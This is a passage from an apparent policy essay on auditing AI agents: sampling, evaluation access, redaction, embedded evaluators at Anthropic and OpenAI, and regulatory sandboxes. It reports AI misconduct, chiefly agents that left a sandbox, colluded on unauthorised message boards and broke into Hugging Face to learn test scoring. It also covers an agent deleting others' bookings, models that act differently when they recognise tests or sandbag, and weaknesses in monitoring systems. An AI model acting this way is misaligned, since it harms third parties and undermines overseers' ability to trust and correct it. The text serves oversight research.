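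Somebody then has to notice the deletion in the records. No team could read 30,000 long logs, so software will do most of the reading, and it will make mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing agents, would have auditors report their detection floor (roughly, the smallest fault they can reliably catch) and their false-alarm rate, if they have measured them. In its model, AI auditors built on the same underlying technology share blind spots, so beyond a certain point adding more of them hardly reduces the chance of missing a fault.

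Auditors can save many runs by choosing the right situations to test. Suppose the agent deletes entries only when somebody else already has the date. Such conflicts occur in one booking in 100, and the agent deletes an entry in one conflict in 100. The overall rate is one in 10,000, but an auditor who tests only conflicts needs about 300 runs instead of 30,000. This is a good reason to let auditors see settings and past complaints, which can help them decide where to look. Targeted testing won't help them find a fault that nobody has thought of.

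### When the agent recognises a test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Language models can often recognise tests, and might then behave better than usual or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task to appear harmless.

Suppose the agent recognises nine in ten tests as tests and deletes nothing during those. The auditor's 30,000 clean runs then provide only as much evidence as 3,000, and the true rate of deletions could be ten times higher than the report implies. In practice, the auditor doesn't know how many tests the agent recognised, and so has no simple way to correct the estimate.

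This has already complicated real evaluations. Charnock and colleagues recount that Apollo Research raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception may have reflected its awareness of the tests. Training can cause a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to do well on the published tests of good behaviour.

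Making tests more realistic and keeping them secret from the developer should both help. Auditors may also be able to tell from a model's activations that it is holding back. For an agent like the one that deleted Ben's entry, logs of real use are probably the best remedy, because they record real bookings. But those logs are full of other people's messages, which makes them some of the hardest records to obtain.

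### An experiment on what auditors need

Most arguments about access assume that more is better. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by varying an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together. They wanted to know whether an auditor who is refused one of these could make up for it with another.

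They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples. They trained the probe 64 times for each combination of resources, with different random choices each time. "Compute" here means the probe's size, measured by its number of parameters, or adjustable values.

| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
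| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three internal layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer who passes off the answer to another query | 1,500 small classifiers | Decision, raw score, three internal layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie in a model's reply | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Text, word probabilities, six internal layers | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

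#### Fairness

The classifiers in the fairness task made yes-or-no decisions from five numbers, one of which marked a person's group. The probe had to estimate the gap between the groups' average results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was fairly large, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can calculate it without seeing the internals. The bias audits in New York City were of this type, so white-box access would have been little help to auditors who couldn't get data from their clients.

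#### Manipulated evidence

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated when asked for the model's answer to a query, by supplying the answer to a similar query that had the opposite result. A company could similarly give an auditor the log of a different run in which nothing went wrong.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that the probe rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With access to only the model's decisions, the probe stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding access to the raw score raised the average by 0.08. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.7. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely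 helped.

So the auditor could catch the cheating only by seeing inside the model. A developer can easily swap one plausible answer for another, but it is harder to fake the several layers of calculation that lead to the answer. Faking them is still possible, and Goyal and colleagues note that an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to catch a developer who tried.

#### Lies

The third task used real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In the training examples, a model was instructed either to answer honestly or to deceive, then asked whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

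Access mattered most here too, and a small amount of it produced a large gain. The internal layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one layer. With 3,000 examples, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

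The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the text, so a legal standard based on tests of one model could give auditors too little access to another.

The scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes did no better than guessing for two of the models. Training on more examples sometimes lowered these scores, probably because the probes had learned peculiarities of the training lies.

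### What the experiment leaves open about agents

None of the audited systems was an agent. Most were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the language models gave single replies to benchmark prompts. They had no tools, memory or permission settings. An agent may do harm through a series of individually reasonable steps without lying, and there is no obvious reason a probe trained to detect lies would flag those steps.

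The researchers also had labelled examples of honesty and dishonesty to train on. An auditor has few labelled examples of agents deleting strangers' bookings, and needs to find faults that nobody has labelled yet. The findings also don't measure the computation needed to run an agent 30,000 times, because "compute" here means the size of the probe.

The exact scores may be too low or too high as estimates of what an auditor could do. A better probe might get more out of the same access. But the researchers' contour charts plot the best of 64 attempts on the test data, which a real auditor could not pick out in advance.

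The study also did not test every kind of access a developer could grant, since its probes used the models' activations but not their weights or training data. It cites an earlier "auditing game" in which a team with weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

The broad lesson probably holds despite these limits. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify a combination of access, data and compute for each kind of audit, instead of always demanding the deepest access. Measuring how often the agent deletes entries resembles the fairness task, so the auditor mainly needs many runs. Checking whether the builder handed over a genuine log resembles the manipulation task and requires records beyond the answers themselves. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that data and compute can replace access, since some flaws,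 such as hidden triggers planted in a model, are very hard to find without white-box access. The lie-detection results partly support them, because on average more data did not fully replace access to the model's internals.

### How the law protects secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods, weights and an agent's standing instructions can qualify. Trade secret protection, unlike a patent, ends once the information becomes public. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to demand confidentiality from every visitor, even about material that looks harmless.

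Trade-secret law lets a company refuse to disclose its secrets and sue people who take or leak them, but it does not stop the company from disclosing them itself. Other laws can forbid disclosure. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy law, which limits who may see some data, and export controls, which may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. If a company says it legally can't show an auditor something, the auditor should ask which kind of law it means.

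Confidentiality agreements are the usual way round these obstacles: the auditor sees the material and promises not to reveal it. But the company drafts the agreement, often as a condition of access, and Brundage and colleagues say that the public rarely sees the terms. An agreement that covers the weights does little harm, but one that covers "all findings" can prevent anyone except the company from learning what the auditor found.

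Companies and evaluators have argued over what evaluators may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. Another source told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can include what a company considers crucial intellectual property.

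*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let reviewers say when it had made large cuts.

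Public-records laws generally let anyone request documents that a government holds, but they usually exempt confidential business information. California and Illinois also exempt AI developers' incident reports.

Governments also withhold information about these reviews. The Trump administration declined to publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a letter in which prominent groups from the left and right asked for its release. Semafor also reported industry fears that companies that weren't briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the scheme. Keeping review criteria secret is much harder to justify than keeping a model's weights secret, because nobody can judge whether a model deserved to pass without knowing what the test required.

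Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the summer's hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates the case, because Hugging Face was first to announce the attack on its own systems, though it did not know whose agents were responsible.

### What the companies fear

Companies have some good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying and remove its safeguards. Even ordinary queries can help someone copy a model's abilities or extract parts of its training data, and the probabilities it assigns to words can reveal details of its design. A description of how a safety filter works could help an attacker get past it.

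Users have an interest in secrecy too. Ana never agreed to let auditors read her emails to clients, and her clients had even less say. Developers also have a reason to limit access, because an evaluator who works for several of them might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It wants assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can keep data safe before they get access. It also warns that assessors may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly if disclosing the methods would reveal sensitive information.

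It is hard to decide what an auditor needs to see, because the auditor often can't tell which document matters until after reading it, and the company has an interest in a narrow answer. The company has a strong case for keeping secret its model weights, which few audits need to take off the premises, and flaws that nobody has repaired, but a weak case for hiding the agent's permission settings or the number of complaints about deletions. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hackers hired to test their security. The risk of a leak justifies rules for handling the material, but it rarely justifies refusing to show it to anyone.

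### Letting an auditor in without letting everything out

#### Secure rooms

The simplest way to give an auditor access without releasing confidential material is to bring the auditor to it. The auditor reads documents in a supervised room or works on a company laptop that records every file opened. In mergers, "clean teams" examine a rival's confidential figures but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. For AI models, the developer can run the auditor's tests on its own servers and return the activations without releasing the weights.

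Inspection in a room the company monitors can give an auditor access to nearly everything. The public can check who went in, how long they stayed and what they asked for if the report includes those details. It can't check the evidence, and neither can a second auditor if the company didn't let the first keep copies. The company can also see what the auditor is looking at, which may allow it to prepare for the next visit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests.

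#### Access in stages

A developer can also start with black-box access and grant more as the risk grows or the evaluator earns trust. Temporary accounts and limits on each person's access reduce what any one evaluator could leak. These measures suit small evaluators, which may not be able to protect a model's internals.

If developers published the level of access they had granted, outsiders could compare their audits. For example, if one company offered word probabilities for 20 days and another allowed a week of ordinary queries, readers could give less weight to the second company's clean result. But granting access in stages also gives developers a reason to promise deeper access later and never grant it, unless a law or contract specifies what triggers the next stage.

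#### Checks that reveal only the result

Some newer techniques are meant to let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The company loads its model and the auditor loads a test into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that releases only the agreed result. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers used.

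*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the enclave idea to a public agency that uses a model to score grant applications. Applicants must not see the model or the scoring rules, because they could then tailor their applications to score well. A company that supplies the model may also want to hide its weights, and the agency may want to keep its scoring rules from that company. Auditors of agents face a similar problem, since both the builder's product and the auditor's best tests lose value if they leak.

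These techniques could give the public something to verify directly. A builder might publish a digital fingerprint of its agent, and the enclave might issue a signed statement that the agent with this fingerprint deleted no entries in 300 calendar conflicts. Anyone could check the signature without trusting the builder's account of the result. They would still have to trust the chip's maker and the auditor's choice of test, and they would need evidence that the version they use has the same fingerprint. The statement also couldn't cover the login that the events firm gave its agent.

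So far this is mostly a prospect. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them for large models.

#### Public summaries of confidential reports

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to a company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else. The public version should state the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. Readers can then spot an audit that never examined the agent's tools, even if they can't check whether its findings are right.

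Summaries are less reliable in AI than in finance because AI auditors have no settled methods. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Other scientists have nothing to dispute in a summary such as "the risk is low." I find this a persuasive case for publishing test methods and results, because outsiders need them to find mistakes. It is a weaker case for publishing weights, users' messages or a working attack, which most disagreements about method don't require.

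A company may still refuse to show the auditor something important. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when the company has no adequate reason for refusing, and that there be a fair way to settle disputes. Financial auditors already have to qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they cannot get the evidence they need. If the builder of the booking agent wouldn't reveal the agent's permission settings, the auditor would have to state in the published report that it could not rule out the agent deleting other people's bookings.

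## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with staff-like access inside an AI company. Such an evaluator can stay long enough to learn which documents to ask for, while an auditor who visits for a week has to know in advance. Although no law required it, Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting embedded evaluators in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

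The main reason for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies is to test models earlier. They used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo had an interest in making this case because it was already working to become an embedded evaluator, but that does not weaken its argument about timing.

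### How the arrangement works

The company invites the evaluator, and the two negotiate which questions the evaluator will answer, which models and dates those questions cover, which records it may read and which employees it may interview. The evaluator's staff usually work in the company's offices, often on its computers. The company reads the draft before publication and marks what it wants removed. The evaluator then publishes the rest under its own name.

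The company can influence the result at every step, and the choice of questions may matter more than the redactions. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, normally secures the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they lose to a redaction, but they have no similar way to judge what an evaluator would have found by asking a question that the company ruled out.

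METR built up to embedding through smaller exercises. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Updates* list two narrower exercises, in which evaluators spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found new weaknesses at both companies. This is good evidence that outsiders with access notice things that staff overlook, though both companies had an obvious interest in learning about these weaknesses.

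### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed public account of evaluators at work inside a company concerns the Hugging Face incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

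1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six closely resemble questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

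The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach went. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

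So the public got an independent account of the agents' actions, but no independent judgment of OpenAI's conduct. An overseer needs that judgment at least as much as the account, because the company, unlike the agents, can be held accountable.

#### What the investigators saw

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts.

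To check how complete this collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors elsewhere could use the same method, which provides stronger evidence than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything.

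The extra visits also changed the report a great deal. Until the third one, for example, the investigators thought a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project, when it was an agent's name.

The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they couldn't query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't test whether it would behave differently if one detail of the situation changed.

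Three people also couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since most were extremely long. They gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold OpenAI model that had supplied the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that the job would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help, but they list their reliance on the model as a limitation. They caught it making mistakes, often had to defer to it anyway, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

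METR doesn't accept payment for such assessments, but OpenAI gave it free API credits to use OpenAI's models. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The credits covered computing, not salaries, so they are a weak reason to suspect bias. However, they mean that OpenAI provided both the evidence and the computing used to analyze it.

#### What they found and what OpenAI removed

OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 of those joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers, and that they knew they were acting outside their task. The test made the problem worse because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets may be impossible to break into by the permitted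 method.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

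### The wish to be invited back

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders investigate the next serious incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

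The defence is reasonable but limited. The report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperating in a crime against another company, so the investigators clearly didn't suppress the main facts. But readers can't tell which sentences the judgment calls affected. The footnote covers both softened adjectives, which hardly matter, and decisions to leave out awkward details, which might.

Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is the most forceful outside criticism of METR's position. It predates Anthropic's formal terms and concerns METR's role there, not the Hugging Face report. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a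 research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

Access is a stronger reason than money to worry about METR's independence. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. But its purpose is to look inside AI companies, and it would have little to do if they stopped inviting it. The footnote shows that METR's own investigators felt this pressure, which supports Gyges on independence. However, METR's work at Anthropic suggests that an evaluator in this position can still contradict its host.

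### What METR could and could not say about Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but used the company's models for free.

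METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see only part of the basis for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, because a faster race is one of the dangers the assessment was about. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table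 showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

METR could also compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

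In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this, which is evidence that invited evaluators don't always endorse their hosts.

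Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The redactions make tests difficult to repeat.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They then carried out the promise of access differently.

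#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The company said it would show evaluators evidence that it couldn't publish and let them report their conclusions. It also works with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights than METR.

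The METR team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified.

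Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms. It was based only on a company document, and Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, though it redacted nothing. But according to the assessment METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR's stay began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next reports should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

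#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later the systems that monitor its models |
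| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal during training |

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Under those terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

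Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The work is closer to consulting than to oversight, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, gives the fullest account of an outside evaluator's conditions. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can bring disputes to the safety committee of the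 OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This condition is hard to reconcile with the reason for letting evaluators in. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was used only internally. If Transluce found another such model behaving the same way, it could tell the board's committee, but not Hugging Face or the public.

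OpenAI may also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay is easier to defend for an unfixed security flaw than for a finding about the company's conduct. Disputes over redactions can also delay publication under either company's terms.

#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees tell an evaluator what it has missed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

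OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if both statements are true, the programme could still fall short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict: he welcomes the four choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make them.

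Neither company's arrangement would help Ben much. The agreed questions at OpenAI are mostly about models that deceive or evade the company that made them, and the agent that removed his booking did neither.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

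The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't settle the dispute from the two accounts, which don't entirely contradict each other. A researcher could have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share information against company policy. METR later signed its November agreement with OpenAI, and the two continued their work together.

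The dismissal probably changed what employees are willing to say, whichever side is right. An employee who hears that a colleague lost a job after talking to METR, but doesn't know exactly which rule the colleague broke, has good reason to keep conversations with evaluators short. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but few people want to risk a legal dispute over a remark in a meeting.

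The November terms clarify the rules for conversations with OpenAI employees but don't make those conversations much easier. NPR reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can ask to add people to the list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

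A list protects the people on it from the sort of accusation Korbak faced, but it doesn't help an engineer who isn't on it and has noticed something management would prefer to keep quiet. That engineer would have to raise the matter with an evaluator in front of the employer. Anthropic's policy of encouraging staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues is better as written, but it will be more credible once an employee has told METR something damaging and kept their job.

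### The comparison with bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The daily routine is similar in that an examiner who spends months in a bank learns which reports matter and whom to ask, and METR's staff can learn the same things at Anthropic.

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, whereas American bank examiners have a legal right to examine a bank's affairs, and obstructing them is a crime. Their agencies can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to change its practices. Unlike a bank, an AI company can veto an evaluator, remove a question or end the evaluation early, subject only to its contracts and public promises.

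Bank examiners also check against definite rules, which set how much capital a bank must hold and how to count it. AI has no such rules, and Cotra adds that AI companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. Even if a law gave METR an examiner's powers, METR would still have no standard for judging when AI is improving AI too fast.

Invited evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners do. METR publishes its conclusions and describes what it had to leave out, whereas bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, so depositors rarely learn what the examiners thought of their bank. Regulators with legal powers may also fail to use them in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them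 quickly enough.

Still, the Federal Reserve could have acted, and had to explain afterwards why it didn't. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. The law requires banks to admit their examiners, but Anthropic would mainly be breaking a promise if it ended access for METR's six staff.

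## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm goes to a regulator and tests a new product under its supervision for a limited time, sometimes with rules relaxed. Engineers also use "sandbox" for an isolated computing environment, like the one OpenAI's agents left before they attacked Hugging Face. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 for financial start-ups. By 2022 such schemes operated in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

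Regulatory sandboxes differ in what they offer firms. Norway's data protection authority gives advice on how the law applies to a project, but doesn't waive any of it. Other regulators waive rules, for example by letting a firm operate without a licence it would normally need. A regulator may also supervise a test on real customers, with or without a waiver. *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, separates all these from "innovation sandboxes", in which a government helps with money or materials. Unlike legal advice, a waiver may expose people outside the firm to new risks by removing a rule that protected them.

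### A booking agent enters the European scheme

Suppose the builder of Ana's booking agent is preparing a new version. When somebody else already has the date Ana wants, the agent will write to that person and offer a swap. The builder doesn't know whether data protection law lets the agent use names from the hall's calendar this way, so it applies to a sandbox under the EU's AI Act.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act sets out the basic procedure. A Commission regulation of 10 November 2026 adds detail, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the regulation's reasoning. The draft rules mentioned below come from an earlier version, the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025).

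#### Getting in

Under the draft, a product qualifies if it is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. The firm could therefore apply with the new version of its agent, but not with the one that deleted Ben's booking. The authority considers why the firm needs a sandbox, what regulators would learn, how the project serves the public interest, and how mature and novel it is. Article 58 gives the authority three months to answer. A rejected firm can appeal. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing.

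#### Agreeing a plan and testing

The builder and the authority then agree on a plan that sets the end date, the goals, the legal duties they will examine and the safeguards. The data protection authority also takes part, because the agent handles people's names. The draft requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents only if the likely risks seem to warrant one.

The test might start with a fake calendar and move on to ten real village halls. If officials find a significant risk that the builder can't reduce, they can suspend the test and must tell the EU's AI Office.

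#### Fines and damages

As long as the builder keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaking the AI Act. The data protection authority also can't fine the builder under data protection law if it helped supervise the test and gave guidance on complying with that law.

The builder is still liable for any damage it does to third parties. If the test agent deleted Ben's entry, he could sue, provided he found out what had happened and the law recognised his loss. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this liability may deter developers from joining. It may, but removing the liability would leave Ben to bear the loss from an experiment he never agreed to.

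#### Getting out

After the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on the test and its lessons. The draft sets a two-month deadline for this report. The builder can also ask for written proof of what it completed. Neither document counts as approval to sell the agent, but the bodies that later check the agent must take both "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent.

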